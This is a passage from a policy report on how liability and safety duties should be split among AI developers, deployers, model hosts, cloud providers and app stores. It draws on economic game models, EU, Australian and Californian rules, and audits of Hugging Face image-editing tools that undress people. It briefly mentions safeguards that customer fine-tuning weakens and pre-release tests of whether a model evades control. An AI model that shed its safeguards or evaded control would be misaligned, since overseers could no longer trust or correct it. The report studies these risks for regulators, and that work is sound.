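Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the agent primarily responsible, but make its suppliers share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, although giving suppliers more responsibility does not obviously favour the company. The proposal suits the hiring example, since the employer chose to let an agent reject people. It would be harder to apply if a regulator could not tell which component had caused the mistake.

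### Who can detect and prevent each risk

The party that can detect a harm may be unable to correct it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. An employer can stop using a biased CV tool immediately, but only the software firm can correct its scoring rule.

The evidence supports the following division, with question marks where it leaves real doubt.

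| Risk | Best able to detect it | Best able to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities before release | The model's developer and any outside testers it admits | The model's developer |
| Unlawfully obtained training data | The firm that collected the data | The same firm |
| An unfair cut-off score | The employer | The employer |
| Bias in a finished CV tool | The software firm or the employer (?) | The software firm |
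| Conflicting hidden instructions | An auditor who can see every layer | The software firm or the model's developer (?) |
| Safeguards weakened by fine-tuning | The firm that fine-tuned the model | That firm or the original developer (?) |
| Phishing and similar misuse | Whoever runs the model or the email service (?) | The email service (?) |
| Harmful acts by an agent | Whoever keeps its logs | The software firm or the employer (?) |

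Whether a firm can detect bias depends on how many results it can see. Suppose 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications apply for a job, and the CV tool shortlists 18 men and 12 women. If the tool treated them alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in three, so the employer could not tell whether the tool was biased. If ten employers had the same results, the total would be 180 men and 120 women, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 1,000. The software firm could therefore detect the bias if its customers shared their results. Researchers could check whether the firm's own tests on invented CVs would also reveal it by comparing those tests with real results from several employers. If the tests found the same gaps, employers would not need to repeat the tests.

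When conflicting instructions cause a fault, an auditor could rerun the same cases with each layer of the system prompt removed in turn. If removing a layer corrected the fault without causing new problems, the firm that controls that layer would be the one that could most easily fix it.

Resolving the dispute over fine-tuning depends on how much modification a developer's safeguards can withstand. Researchers could test several models before and after common kinds of customer fine-tuning, and record how much training it took to weaken each safeguard. If some developers' safeguards lasted much longer than others', it would be reasonable to require developers to build durable ones. If every safeguard failed after a little training, regulators would have to focus on the decision to publish the weights and on tests by the firms that modify them.

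For phishing, regulators need to know what share of attacks each party catches and how many innocent users it blocks. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence on how well developers' monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. Model hosts and email services could test their safeguards on the same simulated attacks, mixed with ordinary marketing emails, and publish both figures.

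For agents, researchers could repeat the same task many times, changing only one factor at a time, such as the model, the tools, the instructions or the users. If mistakes depended mostly on the model, even across different products, its developer would be best able to prevent them. If they depended on which tools the agent could use, the software firm would be best able to do so. The vending-machine tests could not separate these causes because Anthropic improved the model and the oversight together, then moved the system to an office with different users.

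## How a duty on one party changes what the others do

Several organisations in a supply chain can often reduce the same risk, at different costs. A legislature deciding which of them should bear a duty has to consider which can reduce the risk most cheaply. It also has to predict how the others will respond, because a firm that expects someone else to deal with a risk may spend less on it.

### The cheapest avoider

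Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of harm, precautions, badly spread losses and legal administration. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that this meant placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) describes the cheapest cost avoider as the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A court in Venice reasoned this way in 2003, after a girl fell against a glass wall in a school gym. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, whereas the girl could have avoided the danger only by missing the lesson.

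Both the developer and the deployer of an AI product may be able to reduce the harm it causes. Suppose a product's expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 100. The developer can spend 10 to cut this to 60, and the deployer can spend 15 to cut it to 50. If both act, harm falls to 20 when their precautions reinforce each other, but only to 45 when they overlap. The table shows the cost of precautions plus the remaining harm. Its last two columns assume that ten deployers use the product, each with an expected harm of 100, and that the developer spends its 10 only once.

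| Who acts | One deployer, reinforcing | One deployer, overlapping | Ten deployers, reinforcing | Ten deployers, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer | 70 | 70 | 610 | 610 |
| Deployers | 65 | 65 | 650 | 650 |
| Both | 45 | 70 | 360 | 610 |

If there is one deployer and its precautions and the developer's reinforce each other, duties on both parties are best. Once the deployer has acted, the developer's precaution costs 10 and prevents a further 30 of harm. If the precautions overlap, the developer's prevents only a further 5, which is less than it costs, so a duty on the deployer alone is best.

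The second answer changes if there are ten deployers. The 10 that the developer spends now prevents 5 of harm at each deployer, or 50 in all, and a duty on deployers alone becomes the most expensive of the three options. Adding deployers' duties to the developer's would break even, because each deployer would spend 15 to prevent 15 of harm.

Even without a law, the deployers might pay the developer to take the precaution. But if it cost 200 instead of 10, no deployer would buy it alone, because in the reinforcing case it would save each of them only 30. The ten together would save 300, but each would prefer the others to pay. The developer could recover the 200 by charging every customer 20 more, if customers could tell that the product was safer.

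### Damages or safety rules

A deployer that had to pay for all the harm in this example would spend 15 to prevent 50. If most victims never sued and the deployer paid for only a fifth of the harm, the same precaution would save it only 10, so it would not spend the 15. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the general point that deployers' spending on checks falls towards zero as the share of the harm they pay for does. A firm that pays for none of the harm has the least reason to prevent it. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person who approves an AI agent's final step may be held responsible for an error, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused it is not.

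Higher damages can correct for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if a firm has to pay for only one in five of the harms it causes, damages should be five times the harm. This does not work if the firm cannot afford to pay that much.

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that four factors decide whether damages or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Damages work well when firms know much more than the regulator, as an employer does about its own hiring. Rules work better when firms could not pay or would probably escape a lawsuit. An advantage of damages is that the legal system spends money only after harm occurs, although estimates suggest that it then spends a dollar or more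 for each dollar a victim receives.

For the CV tool, these factors conflict, because the employer knows the most but rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue. For catastrophes, the responsible party's inability to pay is a strong reason for rules, even though a regulator may know less about a new AI model than its developer does. Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally best, since regulators lack information and the threat of a lawsuit is often too weak.

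### How a weak standard can lower safety

These arguments mostly treat each firm's response separately. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study how one firm's duty affects another firm's choices. They use a game, which in economics means a formal model of decisions that affect one another. One player develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use. The specialist corresponds to the software firm in the CV example, and no player represents the employer.

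The game proceeds in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make its model and pays for that work.
4. The specialist sees the result, chooses how much safety to add and pays for the addition.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms split as agreed.

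Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If *d* is the developer's level of safety, *f* the final level and *s* the developer's share of revenue, then:

- the developer's profit is *s* × *f* − *d*²
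- the specialist's profit is (1 − *s*) × *f* − (*f* − *d*)²

If the firms split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, the point at which a little more would cost the firm as much as it brought in. This makes final safety 0.50. The table applies the paper's formulas to three possible standards, with the same equal split.

| Minimum standard | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
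|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.40 can do harm even though the product is already safer than that. It lets the developer stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must then reach 0.40 alone. The developer loses some revenue but saves more in costs. Without the standard, cutting its spending would not be profitable, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.25.

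Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak standard on the specialist lowers safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. If they split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. In the paper's own example, the standard is 0.49 and the firms bargain over the split. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

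The paper also proves that the effect cannot occur if the standard is at least as high as the level the firms would reach anyway. A strict standard on the specialist alone can therefore raise safety, as the third row shows. But the developer then does only enough to keep the specialist in business, and any unexpected cost could drive the specialist out.

### Why both firms may want a standard

Standards on both firms bring safety to the same level as the strict standard on the specialist, and leave each firm with more profit than it had without regulation. The firms cannot reach this result through a promise alone, because the specialist would earn more by breaking it. If the developer voluntarily raised its safety level to 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.25 by adding the 0.50 it had promised, but 0.31 by adding only 0.25. The developer would then be left with 0.125, so it would not invest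 in the first place. The law solves this by making the specialist's promise reliable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A contract could sometimes achieve the same result as a legal standard. Firms in the game can bargain over revenue but cannot make binding promises about safety, whereas real firms can put a safety warranty in a contract. The argument for a legal standard is therefore stronger where safety is hard to define in a contract or a small firm cannot afford to enforce one.

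The results also appear when firms choose both safety and performance. The researchers solved 49,686 cases with different standards and revenue splits. Weak standards aimed mainly at the specialist could backfire, and the standards that helped both firms placed roughly equal demands on each. In a separate example with three specialists, a standard that applied only to them lowered safety in two of the three uses.

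### Customers, penalties and measurement

The game assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. This is plausible for a chatbot whose mistakes embarrass the company using it, but less so for a CV-screening tool, whose mistakes harm job applicants rather than the employer who buys it. If safety earned half as much revenue in the example, the firms would reach a safety level of only 0.25 without regulation, and a standard of 0.40 would raise safety instead of lowering it. A standard is therefore less likely to backfire when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, which is also when regulation is most needed.

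Another assumption is that nobody breaks the rules. Suppose instead that a specialist can violate the 0.40 standard and keep selling its product, but may be fined. If the developer has done nothing, the specialist earns 0.04 by complying and 0.0625 by ignoring the rule, so it will comply only if the expected fine is at least 0.0225. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least 0.225, which is more than the specialist's profit without regulation.

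A duty can backfire even when enforcement is weak. If the expected fine were only 0.01, the developer could add 0.05, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist, and final safety would still fall to 0.40.

Regulators also need a way to measure safety, and firms may learn to satisfy the measure without reducing harm. A software firm could train its CV tool to pass a known test that swaps names, without fixing the tool's other biases. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms that adapt to fixed rules a computer can check. About 87% of their strategies stayed at the edge of what the rules allowed. When the simulated regulator adapted its methods on the same audit budget, that share fell only to 80%, while consumer harm fell by about 12%. Most of the reduction in harm disappeared if the regulator did not also check outcomes. The firms were simulated, but the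 findings suggest that a standard should include results from actual use.

The backfiring result also depends on regulators being able to express safety as a minimum level. Colorado's duties on deployers include no such minimum, so the result does not directly apply to them.

### A later game without the backfiring effect

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies using its chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

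In this game, a weak standard on the downstream firms changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier game to that game's simplified costs and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The equations also suggest a more specific reason. Without regulation, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' game adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, whereas Tsoy's firms aim for a total and fill whatever gap the provider leaves. If a firm wants 100 units of safety, it adds 70 when the provider supplies 30 and 90 when the provider supplies 10. Because the firm already brings the total to 100, a legal minimum of 80 gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to others.

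The same logic weakens the case for modest upstream standards. If the law made the provider supply 50 units, the firm would add 50 instead of 70, and the product would be no safer. The standard could still save money, because the provider does the work once for all its customers. An upstream standard would improve safety only if it exceeded the firms' own target. A downstream standard above that target would also improve safety, and it would not make the provider invest less. But very strict standards could lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

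The provider gains more from investing in safety as it serves more firms, and with enough customers it may do all the safety work itself. It can still invest too little, because it bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of what its work is worth to them. This problem resembles that of the precaution costing 200 that no single deployer would buy. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider could help.

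In an extension of the game, dividing existing liability between the provider and the firms affects only prices, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. This result depends on firms being able to pay and unable to escape liability, and Shavell's work shows why those conditions often fail. If it held generally, much of the dispute over which firm should be liable would matter little for safety. Tsoy also assumes similar firms and perfect enforcement, and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results are of little use for judging duties on frontier developers.

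*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses a related game in which the developer chooses how open to make its model. The paper is about openness rules, so it does not settle the disagreement over safety standards.

### Data that could test the two games

Neither result rests on data about how real firms responded to regulation. The most useful evidence would show how downstream firms react when a supplier's safety work changes. Researchers could run the same safety tests on successive versions of a supplier's model, then find out whether its customers did more testing and training when the results got worse. Tsoy's account would fit better if customers compensated in this way, while the danger that Laufer and colleagues describe would be more realistic if they didn't.

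In Laufer and colleagues' game, a standard can backfire only when the specialist does the legal minimum. If one did backfire, products that once exceeded it should fall to just above it. A strict standard can produce the same cluster near the minimum by pulling weak products up, so researchers would need test results from before the law to tell which had happened.

The EU's duties for hiring systems start in December 2027, which leaves a year to collect those earlier results. AI models change so quickly that a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. It would be better to compare developers whose customers are mostly in regulated fields with developers whose customers are not. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of downstream duties, because the EU also regulates general-purpose models.

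The map by Cen and colleagues could help researchers find products that share a supplier. Researchers would also need to know what each firm spends on safety and what it pays for the model, but companies rarely publish either figure. A regulator could collect both in confidence when it introduces a new standard.

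## Duties for cloud services, model hosts, importers and resellers

The game-theoretic models of Laufer and colleagues and of Tsoy have no player for the cloud marketplace in the CV example, which neither built the tool nor rejected anyone. Such intermediaries usually know less about a product's risks than its developer or deployer. But they can often refuse to supply a product or stop supplying it, and a few reach a very large number of users. Their other options depend mainly on whether they sell a finished product, store copies of a model for others to download, or run the model on their own computers.

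### Importers and distributors in the EU

The EU treats high-risk AI systems much like other products that carry a CE mark, and gives duties to the firms that bring them into the EU or resell them there. An importer is an EU firm that puts a system on the EU market under the name of a non-EU firm. A distributor is any firm in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes the system available in the EU. Most resellers are distributors. The duties in *Article 23* and *Article 24* of the AI Act start on the same dates as the provider's, so for hiring tools they begin in December 2027.

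| | Importer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before supply | The provider has completed the conformity assessment, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU, and the system has its CE mark, declaration and instructions | The system has its CE mark, declaration and instructions, the provider and importer have given their names and addresses, and the provider has a quality management system |
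| If it has reason to suspect a breach | Hold the system back until someone has corrected it | Do the same, or if the system is already on sale, correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure another firm does |
| If the system presents a risk | Tell the provider, its representative and the authorities | Tell the provider or importer, and also the authorities if the system is already on sale |
| Records | Keep the declaration, the instructions and any outside certificate for ten years | Give the authorities information about its own checks on request |

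These duties are mostly checks on paperwork. Providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity, so a reseller that finds every document in order has learned only that the provider says its tool complies. The check takes little effort and should catch a provider that has ignored the law altogether, but it will not reveal a biased scoring rule. A reseller has to act only on information it already has, but if six employers complained to it about the same tool, it could hardly claim to have no reason for suspicion.

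When a tool is sold online, there may be nobody to make these checks. If a Canadian firm rents its CV tool directly to a Spanish employer online, there is probably no importer or distributor, although the firm must still appoint a representative in the EU. A marketplace that lists the tool might count as a distributor. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of sites that host AI models, warned that treating such sites as distributors would conflict with the law on user uploads, which generally protects a site from liability until it learns that it is hosting something illegal.

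### Australia's standard for model hosts

The operator of a model download site can see the files, descriptions, uploader accounts and download counts. Like the model's developer, the operator cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, but it can stop further downloads from the site.

Australia has regulated these sites since Digital Policy Alert recorded its new standard taking effect on 22 December 2024. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), written by the country's online safety regulator, calls them "model distribution platforms". It covers any service that offers machine learning models and lets users upload them, wherever the service is based, as far as it serves people in Australia. Its specific duties for model hosts concern child sexual exploitation material and material that promotes terrorism. A host must:

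- require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their models will produce such material;
- reserve the right to restrict or remove a model, and use its rights when it learns that an uploader has broken this rule;
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access, when it learns that someone has used a hosted model to make such material;
- run systems that deter and disrupt attempts to misuse the site in this way;
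- let users report material, including material made with models from the site, and investigate their reports.

A host must have the terms for uploaders, the deterrence systems and the reporting tools in place from the start. Its duties to enforce the terms, act against a model or investigate begin only once a problem comes to light, but it can't just wait for complaints, because it also has a duty to deter and disrupt. What counts as "appropriate" depends partly on the risk and on the size of the service, so a hobbyist's site need not do as much as Hugging Face, the largest general host of AI models. Hosts are exempt from the duty to scan for known abuse images, which applies to file-storage services and AI image generators.

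The standard has already led one host to change its rules. According to eSafety, Hugging Face amended its terms in late 2025 after the regulator warned that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. The terms now require uploaders to take steps to prevent this, and Hugging Face faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to act on breaches. Changing the terms is easier than enforcing them, though, and the change is little evidence of how often the company does so.

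### California's AB 853

California will regulate model hosts for a narrower purpose from 1 January 2027. Under AGORA's text of *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), sites that offer source code or model weights for download may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not add the disclosures required by state law. Under the State of California's *California AI Transparency Act*, these include a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio that is very difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

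The word "knowingly" means that a host does not have to test every upload, but it also gives the host a reason to avoid finding out which models fail to add the mark. A legislature could fix this by requiring a simple check, such as asking each uploader whether the model adds it.

It is also unclear which models the ban covers. Developers must add the marks only if their systems have more than a million monthly users. Read literally, the ban could make a host remove an image generator made by a student who has no such duty. A court might well limit the ban to systems whose developers must add the marks. Either way, someone who downloads a model may be able to switch off the software that adds the mark, so the law will work best against people who use the model without changing it.

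The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for large developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the Act does not list model hosts in that rule. A developer that broke the law for a year could owe about $1.8 million, while a host that offered one unmarked system for the same year might owe $5,000, unless a court counted each download as a violation.

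### How Hugging Face moderates

Hugging Face had no public content rules when it launched its hosting service. Its first terms, in May 2021, banned misleading or unlawful content and anything that infringed other people's rights. They also let the company remove any content that concerned it, but gave little further detail. The company developed a fuller policy after a controversy over GPT-4chan, a language model it hosted. Since June 2023, it has said it will consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

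*Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes three tests a host could apply: what the uploader intended, whether the host knows of misuse, and what the model can do. Intent is the easiest to assess, because a model's name and description often reveal it. Capability is much harder to assess, because a model can reproduce private or illegal material from its training data only when given the right prompt.

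Hugging Face does not always catch models that plainly violate its policies. It bans sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose file names identified them as tools for making pornographic images of female celebrities. A moderator could have found these models by their file names, without running them.

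The strongest evidence concerns Spaces, small web apps that run on Hugging Face's cloud service. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics gave the models behind the site's leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single prompt with no trick wording. Seven of the top nine models produced an image of her undressed. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

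The researchers also ran their own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for. About 73% of requests were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about three in five of all requests. In a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a senator noted that nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor and asked what review the company carried out before such tools went public. These figures describe visitors to a few image-editing apps and should not be generalised to all users of the site.

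Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, built a detector to test the objection that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because they contain arbitrary code written by users. The detector sends a picture to an app, then checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. Of the 55 top-trending image-editing Spaces, 83% used a common framework that lets a program operate the app. The detector found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures.

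This is good evidence that a host can test many of the apps it runs. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the method depends on an arbitrary threshold for matching faces and that it misses fake images of celebrities made without a source picture. They give no error rates, which a regulator would need before making such a test compulsory.

The Australian standard fits Hugging Face's Spaces badly. It requires providers of AI image generators to test their models regularly and prevent them from producing child sexual exploitation material, but it expressly excludes model hosts from this category, even if users can generate images on the host's site. Hugging Face therefore does not have these heavier duties for the apps it is best able to test. The standard's duties for model hosts also do not specifically address sexual images of adults made without consent.

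European law may have a similar gap. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. Before then, Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported the argument that the ban would not address the problem because the tools need not be apps and are available upstream. In July, the French children's commissioner referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

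### Cloud and computing providers

A company that rents out computing power usually does not look at what its customers are computing, but it knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. That information is enough to spot the training of a very large model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. The fine-tuning for the CV tool, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ calculations, would take one chip about 11 days and look like any other small job.

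Proposals for customer checks borrow from banks' duty to know who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The 2023 executive order on which the reporting duty was based set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

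President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The identity checks rested on a separate order from January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, but the proposal appears to have stalled. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, and be able to shut down their work. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 did not restore these duties.

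A government would learn from customer checks about training runs by firms it does not otherwise supervise, including foreign firms. But a developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it, and one that splits its training among several providers might stay below the threshold at each. The checks would also do nothing about harm from small models.

A cloud service that runs finished models for customers can sometimes review their prompts. AWS, for example, can do this for some Anthropic models and might notice an attempted cyberattack. Extending such reviews to every model would let cloud companies read an employer's CVs or a hospital's notes. The EU AI Act has no separate duties for cloud companies, but under Article 25 one that supplies a service used in a high-risk system may need a written agreement with the system's provider.

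### App stores and resellers

An app store can examine an app before listing it, check who made it and remove it later. It has less control over an AI app than over most others, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers and the developer can replace the model without submitting a new version of the app to the store.

China requires app stores to check AI apps before listing them. Its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, sound and images that AI has made or altered, have applied since January 2023. A store must verify that an app has any security assessment and government registration it needs, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, a store must also ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check the developer's material on labelling that content. Like the EU's distributor checks,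 these are mainly document checks, but they apply to a much wider range of AI apps.

Australia regulates app stores through industry codes that its regulator, eSafety, can enforce. Apple and Google removed OmeTV, an app that connects strangers by video, after eSafety raised their obligations under one code with them (eSafety, 2026). OmeTV is not an AI product, but the case shows that a regulator can limit an app's reach by dealing with two companies. A second code for app stores took effect in March 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

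Resellers may be the only firms that know both the supplier and the final customer. For example, the firm that repackaged Amazon's face recognition for exam monitoring was well placed to pass Amazon's warnings to universities and the universities' complaints to Amazon. The EU requires distributors to report risks upstream, but does not generally require them to forward every complaint. A reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on far more duties.

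### Chokepoints and ways around them

The main argument for duties on intermediaries is that there are few of them, and they can act when nobody can reach the developer. In 2026 one provider of a "nudify" website ignored eSafety, the Australian regulator. If the provider also ignores a formal order, eSafety can require search engines to stop listing the site, which they can do without knowing who runs it.

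Hosts could also prevent many further downloads by removing a single model, because one upload can reach many users. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of particular people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each, and 96% of the models targeted women.

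The same study shows that this approach is limited because a determined person can replace what a host removes. Making such a model can take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a powerful home computer. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* that people on underground forums also trade resources across several platforms. Technically skilled users gathered on sites such as 4chan, and less skilled ones on sites such as Reddit. Removal from a popular host would probably hinder the less skilled users much more. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* also lists a peer-to-peer network for sharing models, with no known home country and no content policy, where a regulator would have no one to give an order to.

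### Privacy, mistaken removals and the power of large platforms

Intermediaries' limited knowledge is a convincing argument against requiring them to guarantee that products are safe, but hardly one against requiring them to check a document, answer a complaint or remove a model whose name makes clear it is intended for abuse.

Privacy is a more serious concern where a duty involves searching users' files or prompts. *eSafety mandates file scanning technology, but offers flexibility* (How) reported that Australia's regulator kept its scanning rules for other services despite such concerns, but made some changes. The final standard does not require a service to weaken its encryption. Testing a public app with an invented picture avoids the privacy problem because it doesn't involve reading anyone's private requests.

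Intermediaries may also remove too much, since they risk a penalty for leaving a harmful product up and lose little by taking down a harmless one. *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap made a similar argument in 2026, warning of censorship under an Australian bill that would put a digital duty of care on online services, and that the eSafety Commissioner rejected the warning. Although the companies have an interest in lighter duties, there is a real risk that harmless products will be removed by mistake.

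Suppose a host has 10,000 image tools, of which 500 can undress people. An automated test that catches 90% of the harmful tools and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 450 harmful tools and 475 harmless ones. If the host deleted everything the test flagged, more than half of its deletions would be mistakes. It would be better to restrict a flagged tool while a person reviews it, and to let the uploader appeal. The Australian standard requires neither protection, although *Moderating Model Marketplaces* suggests rules on due process and transparency for model hosts.

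These duties could strengthen large platforms in two ways. Small hosts may be unable to afford reviewers, though adjusting duties to a service's size, as Australia does, should help. A cloud company that sells its own models could also learn about its rivals' plans from customer checks. A law could limit what cloud companies collect in these checks and forbid them to use it for any other purpose. There is little evidence of how large either effect would be.

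### Which duties fit which intermediary

| Intermediary | Duties that fit | Duties that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Importer or reseller | Check the documents, pass on warnings and complaints, stop selling when there is good reason | Repeat the developer's tests |
| Host of downloadable models | Act on reports, remove models openly meant for abuse, keep uploaders' details | Monitor use after download |
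| Host that runs models for the public | The same, and test popular tools for serious and recognisable abuse | Guarantee that no tool can cause harm |
| Cloud provider | Identify customers who rent enough power to train a frontier model, and be able to cut them off | Read every customer's data |
| App store | Check the developer's identity and any required registration, remove apps on a lawful order | Test an app again whenever its model changes |

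Better evidence could change three of these judgements. Hosts and regulators could run detectors like Bouchaud and Faddoul's on a random sample of apps and have people check the results. If mistakes were rare, it would be reasonable to require testing by every large host that runs models. If they were common, those hosts should only have to review tools that users have reported.

Researchers could also measure whether removals reduce abuse or just move it. In late 2025 a company withdrew three nudify services that had received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. Researchers could compare traffic to similar sites before and after the withdrawal. If nearly all the visits moved to those sites within weeks, regulators would gain more from acting against several hosts and search engines at once than from pursuing them one at a time.

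It is unclear how many large training runs a government would learn about only through cloud providers' checks on their customers. A regulator could ask the biggest providers for confidential totals of the runs above 10²⁶ calculations and compare them with the models that developers have already disclosed. If the two matched, the checks would add little except paperwork. A substantial number of unexplained runs would be a strong reason to revive the American proposal.

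## Whether risk assessment should be required before release

Hosts and resellers mostly act once a product is in use, when it may already have done harm. In a pre-release risk assessment, a firm examines and documents a product's likely harms while it can still change the product or hold it back. From December 2027, the EU will require firms that sell hiring tools to do most of this work. Colorado repealed its requirement for yearly impact assessments before any employer had to do one.

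### What an assessment involves

The firm first writes down the product's intended uses and other foreseeable uses. It then works out whom those uses could harm, runs tests, chooses safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Finally, someone with the authority to block the release decides whether it goes ahead. A CV tool and a general-purpose model go through the same steps, though the work involved is very different.

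| Step | CV tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Ranking job applicants, and foreseeable misuse such as choosing staff for redundancy | Too many to list, so the developer describes abilities and broad groups of users |
| People affected | Applicants, especially from groups that past hiring disfavoured | Users, their customers and people with no connection to the product |
| Tests | Pairs of CVs that differ only in name or order | Attempts to obtain dangerous help or make the model evade control |
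| Safeguards | Human review, and separating the CV's text from the scoring rules | Training to refuse, monitoring, and security for the weights |
| Remaining risk | Bias too small for the tests to detect | The chance that someone defeats the safeguards, and the damage that could follow |
| Decision | Sell, sell for some jobs only, or fix first | Release to everyone, release to selected customers, or hold back |

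The software firm can write tests with right answers, because two CVs that differ only in the name should get the same score. The model's developer can't do this for uses it doesn't know about, so it looks mainly for abilities that would be dangerous if widely available. Neither assessment can replace the other, because the model's developer never sees the scoring rule and few software firms could recognise when a model is giving dangerous help with weapons.

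The decision on whether to release a product means little unless the firm has settled beforehand which result would stop the release. If a software firm finds a week before launch that men's and women's shortlisting rates differ by four percentage points, it will be tempted to decide that the gap is acceptable.

### Record, publish, check or ask permission

A legislature can make the firm keep a record of its assessment, publish it, have an outsider check it, or obtain permission before release.

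| Rule | What it adds | Main weakness | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and keep a record | Evidence that a regulator or court can demand later | Nobody outside may read it until something goes wrong | The technical documentation for hiring tools in the EU |
| Publish | Customers and researchers can criticise it | The firm chooses what to emphasise | The release reports that Illinois will require |
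| Outside check | Someone else tests the firm's claims | It depends on the checker's access and independence | Outside assessors for some biometric systems in the EU |
| Permission | A regulator can stop the release | Delay, and a judgement the regulator may be unable to make | Licensing of new medicines |

Published risk reports can reveal more than sceptics expect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page report that Anthropic issued in August 2026, Mowshowitz admits he had doubted the value of such reports. This one contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming. But Anthropic wrote it voluntarily, and a company that published only because the law required it might disclose much less.

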